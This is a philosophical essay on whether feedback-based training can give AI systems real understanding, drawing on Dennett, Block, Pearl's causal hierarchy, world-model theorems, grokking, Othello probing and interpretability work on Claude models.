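One could build a long series of systems between a thermometer, which understands nothing about the weather, and a good meteorologist, who understands a lot, with each system slightly more capable than the last. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for the point in such a series where real understanding begins. If he was right, the thesis looks odd, because it implies that feedback could keep improving a system forever without the system reaching that point.

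### Competence before comprehension

Dennett, in *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, credited Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with the same insight, which he called "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produced wings and eyes, although it comprehends nothing. Turing worked out how a machine could do arithmetic perfectly without any part of it knowing what arithmetic is. A 2017 blog post, *natural selection and Direct Instruction*, quotes Dennett's remarks on bacteria and trees, which benefit from abilities they don't need to understand, and uses them to support Direct Instruction, a way of teaching in which pupils practise small steps and a teacher corrects them immediately.

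In a talk for Big Think, Dennett described comprehension as the effect of many competences rather than their source. This reverses the usual assumption that comprehension comes first, and that a cook can rescue a curdled sauce because she understands sauces. One part of a brain detects edges and another picks out a familiar voice, but neither understands what it is doing. Such parts combine into abilities, which combine into larger ones, until some combinations "deserve to be called comprehending". Each layer is only partly competent, and Dennett used the word "sorta" for the cases in between.

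Dennett's best example is a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor". She sorta understands her sentence. She may know that doctors make people better, but not that they need a licence, or that a doctor of history can't treat her cough. She will understand more at ten, and more still if she goes to medical school. Big Think quotes Dennett as saying that there is "no principled line" above which true comprehension is found, "even in our own case". Evolution poses the same difficulty, since parents who comprehended nothing presumably never had a child who comprehended fully. Dennett argues that anyone who says feedback can never produce *true* comprehension relies on a line that doesn't exist in biology.

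However, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett advised against crediting an animal with comprehension if we can explain its behavior without it. The primatologist Frans de Waal thinks that when chimpanzees behave like us, the simplest assumption is that their minds work like ours. Dennett found this assumption attractive but recommended setting it aside. By the same rule, fluency alone is not enough reason to credit a chatbot with comprehension.

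### More connections and better ones

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, reached a graded view of explanatory understanding in another way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find in Ludwig Wittgenstein, Jonathan Kvanvig, Stephen Grimm and Wayne Riggs the shared idea that to understand something is to see how its parts connect. Knowing a single fact, such as that high tide is at noon, is roughly all or nothing. But a subject has many connections, and a person can grasp more or fewer of them.

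Understanding can also be more or less accurate. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example of a child who has learned that human beings descended from apes. Strictly, people and today's apes share an ancestor, but the child still understands more about human origins than one who thinks that species never change. Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood understanding can include. As Chen and colleagues explain, some point out that physicists use imaginary frictionless slopes to understand real ones. Others reply that such a model helps only through its accurate parts.

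Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars had been and could estimate its position between observations. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, but could not explain the ellipse. Isaac Newton showed that the ellipse follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss explained why the force weakens at that rate by showing that a field spreading evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. Each understood the orbits better than the one before, and it would be strange to say that only one of the four understood them.

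Unlike these astronomers, people often can't be ranked by how well they understand something. A fisherman may know to the minute when his boat will float without knowing why, while a physicist who can explain the tides may still misjudge them and run aground. Neither understands tides better overall, which is presumably why Kim separates three dimensions of understanding instead of using a single scale.

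### Criteria for machines

Beckmann and Queloz apply the idea of seeing connections to language models, and distinguish three varieties of understanding according to what a model connects.

*Conceptual* understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, researchers found a pattern of activity, called a feature, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under different descriptions, in different languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was involved. To test whether the model used the feature, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

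*State-of-the-world* understanding connects such features in ways that match the facts. A model might link its feature for Marie Curie to its feature for physicists. The links can be fixed during training, or the model can update them as a situation changes. *Principled* understanding connects the facts themselves, by replacing stored cases with a compact procedure that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's clearest case is the small network mentioned earlier that learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles, so it could correctly add pairs it had never seen.

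According to Beckmann and Queloz, it is hard to say whether a large model understands something on a given occasion because good mechanisms, rough shortcuts and memorised answers all run at once, and the good mechanisms don't always determine the output. They call this a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimated the total at roughly 92, others computed the last digit, and combining these results gave 95. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them and looking for a simpler explanation.

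They add that a procedure learned in training is "crystallized", whereas "fluid" understanding means working out a new principle on the spot. In 2025, they reported that the language models of the time were usually worse at this than people, citing the ARC tests, in which the test-taker must work out a rule from a few before-and-after pictures.

Freeborn's account covers any system, not just language models. In his terms, a system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

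1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target. In a trained network, these include the fixed steps that turn measurements into inputs and outputs into predictions.
4. The system can use the model to work out, at least approximately, what the property will be.

Freeborn's "fractured understanding" hypothesis is that deep learning systems often meet these conditions, but usually in a patchy way. A large network can fit its data with one general rule or with many local ones, and training tends to find the local ones first. Once these have made the error small, the network is under little pressure to reorganise. Freeborn expects such a network to show five symptoms. Its internal variables don't match the natural ones, and it has many local rules where a few principles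 would do. A tiny change in the input can move it from one rule to another and spoil the answer. Some of its rules hold only in the training data, and it mixes factors that it would need to separate to reuse.

Chen and colleagues provide a procedure for making a claim of the form "S understands T" precise enough to assess, but they don't offer their own definition of understanding. You first specify the target T and the system S, which might be a trained network alone, a network with tools, or a network and a person working together. You then say whether understanding consists in having the right internal model, the right abilities, or both, and you may add a requirement about the system's history or experience. Before giving a verdict, you check whether the evidence fits the claim, and narrow the claim if it doesn't.

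### A network that predicts tides

Imagine a small network that receives a date and time and predicts the height of the water in one harbour. Its developers trained it on prediction error, using hourly readings from a gauge over one year. It now predicts the following year's tides to within a few centimetres in calm weather. When researchers examine it, they find that it computes something very close to this:

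height = mean level + 2.0 × cos(2π*t*/12.42 − *a*) + 0.7 × cos(2π*t*/12 − *b*)

Here *t* is the time in hours, heights are in metres, and *a* and *b* set the timing of the two waves. The Moon causes the wave that repeats every 12.42 hours, and the Sun causes the one that repeats every 12. When their peaks coincide, high water is 2.7 metres above the mean. About a week later, the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other, and high water is only 1.3 metres above the mean. Modelling the tides in a real harbour takes dozens of such waves, but two are enough here. Nothing in the network represents the Moon, the Sun or gravity.

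By Freeborn's criteria, the network understands the height of the water in this harbour to some degree. It has not memorised the readings, because a year of hourly readings is 8,760 numbers, and the formula needs only seven: the mean level, and the size, period and timing of each wave. He states the general test as

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

The left side is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of whatever details it leaves unexplained, such as the effects of wind. The right side is the length of the raw data. A system compresses the data if the left side is smaller. A rule could do this by exploiting an accident of one year's readings, so Freeborn also requires the system to keep succeeding under changes that shouldn't matter. This network works in a new year. A network with a separate rule for each month might predict nearly as well but be much more fractured.

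Freeborn reaches a similar verdict about a network he trained to fit curves to Brahe's observations of Mars's position in the sky. It captured real regularities, including the stretches when Mars seems to move backwards, and he credits it with a very minimal understanding. He built another version on the assumption that planets follow ellipses. It estimated the eccentricity of Mars's orbit, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093. Freeborn thinks this version understood more, but admits that one can question how much of the credit belongs to its built-in assumptions.

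By Beckmann and Queloz's criteria, the harbour network seems to have principled understanding, the highest of their three varieties, because it has replaced thousands of cases with a compact procedure that covers new ones, as the clock-arithmetic network did. Yet it has almost none of the conceptual understanding that is supposed to come first. It has never been given different descriptions of the tide, and it couldn't recognise one in a photograph.

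The comparison with clock arithmetic is also less close than it looks. A procedure that adds correctly contains the reason its answers are right, because there is nothing more to the sum than the rule. But tides have a cause that the two waves leave out. If the Moon were twice as far away, its tidal pull would fall to about an eighth, and the 2-metre wave would shrink to about 25 centimetres. The network has found the principle of the pattern, but it can't predict this change because its formula doesn't include distance.

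With Chen and colleagues' procedure, the verdict depends on the target and on the notion of understanding:

| Notion of understanding | Target: water heights in this harbour | Target: tides in general |
|---|---|---|
| The right internal model | Yes, the two waves | No, since it has nothing about gravity |
| The right abilities | Yes, in calm weather | No, since it can't say what a more distant Moon would do |
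| Added requirement: the right history | Met, because the readings came from this water | Doubtful, because they came from only one harbour |
| Added requirement: experience | No evidence that it meets this | No evidence that it meets this |

It also matters which system we are assessing. Suppose an experienced harbourmaster uses the network's forecasts and corrects them when a storm is coming. The harbourmaster and the network together may understand the harbour better than either does alone, but we can't credit the network with the harbourmaster's share of that understanding.

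By Freeborn's criteria, the network has a modest degree of understanding. By Beckmann and Queloz's, it has the most advanced kind without the most basic. By Chen and colleagues' procedure, it understands the harbour but not the tides. People can reach these different verdicts while agreeing about how the network works. On all three accounts, it does better than a table of readings would.

### Getting off zero

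Some systems may have no understanding at all, even if no sharp line separates understanding from its absence. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees and still said he understood no Chinese. The blog post *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2013), a reply to Dennett's essay of the same title, similarly objects that there is a threshold below which a system has no comprehension, even if there is no threshold above which its comprehension is true.

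The sceptic's thesis doesn't depend on a sharp line between understanding and its absence either. Midnight is clearly night, even though no particular minute separates day from night. Similarly, a sceptic can admit that children and chimpanzees are hard cases and still hold that trained networks clearly lack understanding.

The fact that understanding comes in degrees also doesn't guarantee that a given method can increase it. Loudness comes in degrees, but a bell hanging in a vacuum makes no sound however hard you strike it, because there is no air to carry the sound. If understanding requires something that training never supplies, such as consciousness, then a billion updates to a network could likewise produce no understanding.

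If understanding comes in degrees, it is harder to defend the earlier argument that many small updates can't do what no single one does. That argument holds only if each update adds no understanding at all, just as each blow to the bell adds none. Sceptics have to show that this is true of every update, and those who think feedback can produce understanding have to show that some updates add to it.

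On Freeborn's account, zero understanding would be pure memorisation, in which the system's description grows in step with its data. A tide table of a year's 8,760 hourly readings contains no information about the next hour except by accident, and adding another year of readings makes it longer without compressing anything. A system that learns only in this way has no understanding, however much data it receives.

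The clock-arithmetic network started out close to that condition and left it in the sudden change that researchers call grokking. Freeborn explains that this depended on "weight decay", a penalty for large parameters that favours simpler solutions. Without it, the network keeps memorising indefinitely. The subject also had to contain a simple regularity, and the network had to be able to represent it. The sceptic is therefore partly right, because further correction of wrong answers was not enough by itself. But training also minimises the penalty, so on Freeborn's scale optimisation can take a system from no understanding to some.

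A sceptic will answer that this is the wrong scale.

### Whether such accounts change the subject

In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, built a brass machine whose wheels and pulleys added up waves like the harbour network's and drew the coming tides on paper. The machine seems to meet all four of Freeborn's conditions. He might accept that, since he introduces his Mars example by imagining a mechanical neural network at the court of Emperor Rudolf II. But most people would say that Thomson understood the tides and his machine didn't. A critic may therefore object that a definition that counts the machine as understanding the tides describes something other than understanding.

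Freeborn partly concedes this. He calls his account deliberately thin and doesn't claim to analyse the ordinary concept of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz are similarly careful when they describe a feature as a "functional analogue" of a concept. A defender of the thesis could therefore accept every experiment they cite, agree that training produces systematic or principled understanding as they define it, and still maintain that it never produces real understanding.

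The natural reply is to ask what difference real understanding makes. Suppose two harbourmasters give the same forecasts, notice the same faulty readings, work out equally well how a new sea wall will alter the tide, and explain all this equally well. Suppose they would also match each other in any other situation we could invent. If only one of them understands tides, that difference can't explain anything either of them does. Yet we ordinarily cite understanding to explain what people do, as when we say that a mechanic fixed an engine she had never seen *because* she understood engines. An understanding with no effect on performance would therefore also depart from the ordinary concept.

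Chen and colleagues argue that a model inside a system contributes to understanding only if it affects what the system does. If somebody kept misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to say that they understood it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded the law.

This is a good answer to someone who claims that explanatory understanding is something over and above all these abilities. But it shows only that understanding must affect performance, which leaves open whether whatever produces the performance is understanding. A large enough table could produce a lot of the same performance. The answer also doesn't address felt understanding. If one harbourmaster experiences everything falling into place and the other experiences nothing, that real difference might matter a great deal to how we should treat them, even if it never affects their forecasts.

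The brass machine is less troubling once we specify what it is supposed to understand, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Much of our reluctance comes from hearing "the machine understands the tides", which is false on almost any account, since the machine can't explain why tides happen. "The machine has a slight grasp of how the water rises and falls in this harbour" still sounds odd, but the claim is so small that it is no longer clear what we would be denying. Defenders of the graded view can't use this small claim as evidence for a large one. A system that is above zero on Freeborn's scale may still be very far from understanding what a tide is.

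### Mitchell's case for better tests

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers can't yet judge today's models because they lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works differently from human intelligence, so a test that reveals understanding in a person may reveal something else in a machine. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, who can't tell us what they are thinking.

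Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do mathematics in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

Hans is also a warning against using degrees carelessly. He understood no arithmetic, but someone who saw him get nine sums out of ten right might have said that he mostly understood it. His owner had trained him for years with rewards of food, and this had made him very good at a different skill, reading people. So a high score shows that feedback has given a system some ability, but it takes a well-designed test to find out which one.

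Mitchell's caution applies to confident sceptics as much as to enthusiasts. It applies less to small networks whose workings researchers have traced in detail, because they can check directly how the network gets its answers. They usually can't do this with a large model, and Beckmann and Queloz agree that one can't tell from even broad success whether it came from a unifying principle or many separate shortcuts.

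However, better tests won't settle every dispute. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One cites its internal representations, another its excellent test scores, and a third its training history, while the fourth asks whether it has any experience of anxiety. A better test might change the mind of the scientist who relies on scores, but it would give the one asking about experience no reason to switch sides unless that scientist first agreed that the test measured experience.

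## Whether good performance requires a model of the world

People who judge a system by its test scores assume that it couldn't answer a wide enough range of questions well without some understanding. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that he thought refuted this assumption. If he was right, feedback could perfect a system's behavior without producing any understanding. But this is a concern about trained systems only if training could produce something like Block's machine.

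### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block considers every conversation that two people could type within an hour. The number is finite, because English has a finite number of words and only so many can be typed in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which the second speaker always says something sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores these conversations. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the user answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

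The machine can keep up any one-hour conversation, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. (*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.)

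Block considered the objection that nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to converse for an hour, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that a version of it might be physically possible, for instance if matter somewhere can be divided without limit, but that his argument depended only on its being logically possible. Logical possibility is enough to refute a *definition* of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, but it gives us little reason to think that any actual system works this way.

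Training certainly couldn't find such a table. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

If developers trained the model on 100 trillion tokens, and a different string began at each token, the training data would contain one in every 10⁸⁰ possible strings. Most possible strings are gibberish, so this exaggerates the problem, but Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, and the training data would contain at most one in 10¹⁶ of those. Correcting one entry in a table also leaves every other entry unchanged, so feedback on the sentences in the training data would not improve the table's responses to the rest.

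The physical obstacles also look more serious than Block suggested. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, starts from the estimate that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times a second. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would run out of room after 5.6 seconds of conversation. A machine the size of the universe, storing a bit in every cube 10²⁰ times narrower than a proton, would last about 37 seconds, ignoring the time signals take to cross it. Making it ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

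A model that replies sensibly to sentences nobody has written before must have compressed its training text into something that is far smaller than a lookup table and also gives answers in new cases. It doesn't follow that the model represents anything in the world. On the sceptical picture that Beckmann and Queloz set out to challenge, a language model has learned which words tend to follow which, such as "dog" after "The best pet is a", and many rough rules of the same sort. These patterns would also compress the text. The dispute is about whether training ever also teaches a model the structure of what the text describes.

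Researchers call such a structure a world model, though they use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports its use for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. For understanding, the relevant kind is an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged or changes, and that the system uses.

### What watching cannot teach

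For one kind of training signal, mathematicians and computer scientists have proved something that looks very much like the thesis. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions about causes into three layers: seeing (what does this symptom tell us about the disease?), doing (if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?) and imagining (would it have gone away without the aspirin?). In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove that information from a lower layer almost never settles every question in a higher one, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem.

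One of their examples needs only two variables, whether a patient gets a drug and whether the patient recovers. Imagine it as two hospitals. At the northern hospital, the staff toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and the drug does nothing. Half the patients recover with it and half recover without it. The southern hospital has four equally large groups of patients:

| Southern patients | Get the drug? | Recover? | Would recover with the drug? |
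|---|---|---|---|
| Incurable | Yes | No | No |
| Curable by the drug | No | No | Yes |
| Would recover anyway | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would recover anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two hospitals produce identical records. In each, a quarter of patients get the drug and recover, a quarter get it and don't recover, a quarter recover without it, and a quarter neither get it nor recover. The best prediction a learner can make from these records is a 50% chance of recovery for every patient at either hospital, which gives an average loss of 0.69. But if both hospitals gave everybody the drug, half the northern patients and three quarters of the southern ones would recover. More records of the same kind wouldn't help the learner predict this difference.

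Records can also mislead. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop, and everyone else who takes it dies.

The "almost" in the theorem means that a set of causal mechanisms chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), there are no exceptions between seeing and doing unless one adds assumptions about the causes.

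This result shows that no amount of a specified signal is enough, but it applies only to that signal. The hospitals could measure the drug's effect by giving it to randomly selected patients. Even without a new experiment, a learner that knew how the staff chose whom to treat could sometimes work out the effect from the old records. Bareinboim and colleagues devote much of their work to such inferences, and warn against treating the theorem as a general proof that they are impossible.

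It is also less damaging to language models than it first appears. A model in pretraining only receives text, but some of that text reports experiments. "We gave the drug to half the patients at random, and 75% of them recovered" is information about doing, even for a reader who took no part in the experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning in the layer of doing, because the learner acts and then receives the result. But when a chatbot is rewarded for its answers, the results it receives are the reactions of the people or programs that grade it, not the effects of a drug on patients.

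Human scientists face the same limits. Suppose a perfect trial shows that a drug makes no difference to the overall death rate. The drug might do nothing, or it might save exactly as many people as it kills. We can't determine from the trial alone whether a patient who took the drug and died would otherwise have lived. Doctors who answer that question rely on a theory of how the drug works, which must come from outside the trial.

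### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The cyberneticists hoped to show that good control always requires a model. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, the builder of the Homeostat, published a theorem in a paper called "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". What they proved is weaker than the title. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that Conant and Ashby's "model" could be a trivial rule, and offer a stronger theorem about agents that cope with change.

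In the hospital example, suppose an agent wins a pound for correctly betting on whether a patient will recover. We tell it that, with probability *p*, the hospital will give every patient the drug, and that otherwise a disaster will prevent anyone from recovering. At the southern hospital the chance of recovery is ¾ × *p*, so the agent should bet on recovery whenever *p* is above two thirds. At the northern hospital the chance is ½ × *p*, so it should bet against recovery for every *p* below 1. If we raise *p* gradually and see the agent switch to betting on recovery at two thirds, we can calculate that the drug gives patients a 75% chance of recovery, which the records left out.

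Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, the best decisions under a large enough set of changes to the environment determine the full causal diagram of everything that affects the payoff, with all its probabilities. This includes variables that the agent can't observe. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, they determine an approximate diagram, which may lack some of the weaker causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions.

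Richens and Everitt make demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable without retraining, though we may tell it what has changed. Its decision must not affect the outcome, just as betting on a patient's recovery doesn't affect whether the patient recovers. The best decision must also depend on the state of the world, since an agent that should always do the same thing doesn't need to know anything about it. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. She can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed, so to make good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

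They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where "understanding" means having learned a causal model. They also say that a simple reward signal may not be enough to teach one. An agent that had seen only the two hospitals' records couldn't bet well at both hospitals, however often it was rewarded for predicting those records. The theorem shows that if feedback has made an agent adaptable enough, the agent has learned a causal model, but it doesn't guarantee that feedback will produce one.

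However, the agent has "learned" a causal model only in a weak sense. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, so someone who knew all the decisions could compute the model. They don't show that the agent has anything like a diagram inside it. A table listing the right bet for each hospital and every value of *p*, to two decimal places, would let us recover the effect of the drug quite accurately, but it would be no more intelligent than Block's machine. The theorem can't rule out such a table. For that, we need the separate argument that in any rich setting the table would be too big to learn or store.

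### Agents with long-term goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot can keep looking at a room and reacting to it without storing a description of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* whether this could work for an agent that can achieve many different goals.

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with some probability we don't know. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than 30 times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. We can estimate how often the door opens by varying the number 30 and seeing where the robot changes buttons.

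Richens and colleagues use either-or goals of this kind to recover the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Let *n* be the largest number of stages in the goals that the agent can handle, and suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

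If the door opens half the time and the robot achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 stages, the error is at most about 0.07. Reducing that limit to a tenth requires goals of 10,001 stages. Agents that plan further ahead must therefore have more accurate information about how their actions change things.

This conclusion doesn't follow for agents that care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about how likely each outcome is. To get one immediate result, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. So their work doesn't refute Brooks's approach for a robot that only reacts.

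They also tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and finds that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model. As in the earlier theorem, "contain" means that the agent's choices determine the model. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what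 the agent knows. The recovered model also needn't show which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An agent could therefore pursue any goal in familiar surroundings and still lack the causal knowledge to adapt when they change.

### From memorised sums to a rule

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it uses a model. Two experiments on small networks show that a trained network can have an internal representation of the relationships between its training examples, which Bishop denied in 2021.

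The network that learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock is the better understood of the two. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered grokking, the sudden change from memorising to generalising, after leaving a training run going while on holiday. Neel Nanda and colleagues then worked out what had happened inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

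Their clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained a small network on 30% of these and kept the rest for testing. After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorised them but still got most of the test sums wrong. Its test results barely improved for roughly the next 8,000 passes. Then they improved sharply, and by about 14,000 passes the network was answering almost every sum correctly, without any new examples.

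Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network scored each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* by adding up waves of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When *c* is the right answer, each wave has its highest possible value, which is 1. When *c* is one too high or too low, the five values are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all the waves had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answers on either side of it about −2.

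The change was also less sudden than it looked from the test results. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five waves from the network's output at various stages of training and checked how much worse it did on the training sums, to measure how far it already relied on the rule. That reliance had been growing throughout the long period when test results hardly changed. The results improved when the network discarded its memorised answers, which had been interfering.

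As Freeborn explains, the memorised answers and the rule both got every training sum right, so it was the penalty on large parameters that favoured the rule. The experiment refutes the claim that training can only accumulate cases, although clock arithmetic is unusually tidy and few subjects have a five-term formula.

### A board that the network never saw

Othello is a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games, each given as a list of squares. The model received no picture of the board and no information about which squares were next to each other. After training, it proposed an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time.

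The model could hardly have memorised enough games to do this. To check, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the data, and trained another model on the rest. Its error rate on the removed games was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. Similar probes of an untrained network misclassified about 26%, so most of the information came from what the model had learned and not from the probe's training. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, but Nanda later found that they work well if they are trained to read which discs belong to the player about to move, instead of which are black. The model had evidently represented the board in a way that suited its task but that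 the researchers hadn't thought of.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the model's activity so that, according to the probe, one disc had changed colour, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, the model averaged 2.68 mistakes about which moves were legal before the edit and 0.12 after it. The average also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, for arrangements of discs that no real game could reach, where the model couldn't have been recalling a similar game.

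This evidence is stronger than Jin and Rinard's results with the Karel robot, which came from probes without such edits. But the term "world model" might suggest more than the evidence shows. Li and colleagues found a representation of the current state, which Richens and colleagues distinguish from a model that predicts how actions change the state. The Othello model must somehow update its representation of the board after each move, but the probes don't reveal how.

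### Evidence from larger models

A model trained on a game with fixed rules benefits from tracking the board exactly. Ordinary text is messier, and researchers can trace only some of what a large model does with it, but they have found comparable structures in models trained on text. Kim describes work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on Llama 2, a family of text-trained models from Meta. The researchers could use linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical events from the models' activity.

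In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas on the way to answering "Austin", though it also had a more direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was combining two separate facts, and it could reuse the step from state to capital with a different state.

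An agent that learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone supports the thesis even more strongly. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can easily get one stuck. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found that the agent's internal activity encoded the routes along which it would push the boxes, although its designers had given it no model of the game and no planning procedure. When they altered this activity, the agent followed different routes. Richens and colleagues cite this work as a sign that agents can learn to plan without anyone building planning into them.

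Another line of research compares networks with each other. Kim reports that as models of images and models of text improve, they agree more about which things are similar. In 2025 Edamadaka and colleagues found the same trend in models of small molecules, inorganic materials and proteins, which often had no training data in common. Kim argues that only the world could have pushed such different systems in the same direction. This argument is indirect, and it became weaker in 2026, when Gröger and colleagues showed that the usual measures of similarity exaggerate the agreement between large networks. After they corrected for this, much of the overall convergence disappeared, though the networks still agreed about which things are close neighbours. In any case, we can't tell from a resemblance between two networks whether either of them uses what they share. The edited Texas features and Sokoban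 routes are better evidence of use.

### Whether a model that the system uses is enough

A system can track something without grasping it, as a thermometer tracks temperature. Beckmann and Queloz adopt a stricter standard from recent philosophical work, under which an internal feature represents something only if it helps cause the system's behaviour and explains why that behaviour succeeds. The Othello model's internal board meets this standard. But the bend in a thermostat's metal strip arguably does too, so meeting the standard may show what a state represents without showing whether the system understands it.

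A weather service's supercomputer is a harder case, much like Thomson's brass tide machine. It uses a detailed model of the atmosphere for every forecast, yet few people would say that it understands the weather. If it doesn't, then having and using an accurate model isn't enough for understanding.

The supercomputer seems to lack flexibility. It runs its equations when an operator tells it to, but it can't work out that the same equations could help answer a farmer's question about frost, or suspect that they are wrong when its forecasts keep failing. A human forecaster can do both. If that is the difference, then understanding requires a model that the system can apply to many purposes and revise when its predictions fail, and training might produce those abilities too.

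The argument from flexibility is fairly strong for explanatory understanding. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) explains the philosopher James Woodward's view that a causal claim is a claim about what would happen under interventions. On that view, an agent that could reliably say what would happen if the southern hospital treated everybody, nobody or only the incurable would largely know why patients there recover.

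The Othello model represents the state of a board, but this doesn't show that it has semantic understanding, because nothing in its training distinguishes a board from any other system with the same structure. The lists of moves it was trained on would have been identical if the squares had been 64 villages changing hands in a war. Whether its states are *about* discs therefore depends on the disputes over reference and selected function, which no probe can settle.

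Bishop rejects the whole approach. Pearl has complained that deep learning amounts to "just curve fitting" and recommends giving machines the ability to reason about causes. Bishop replies that a machine that reasoned about causes would still be computing, and that computation can't produce understanding. This position is consistent, but no result about Othello or Sokoban could support it or count against it, so it depends entirely on arguments such as the Chinese room.

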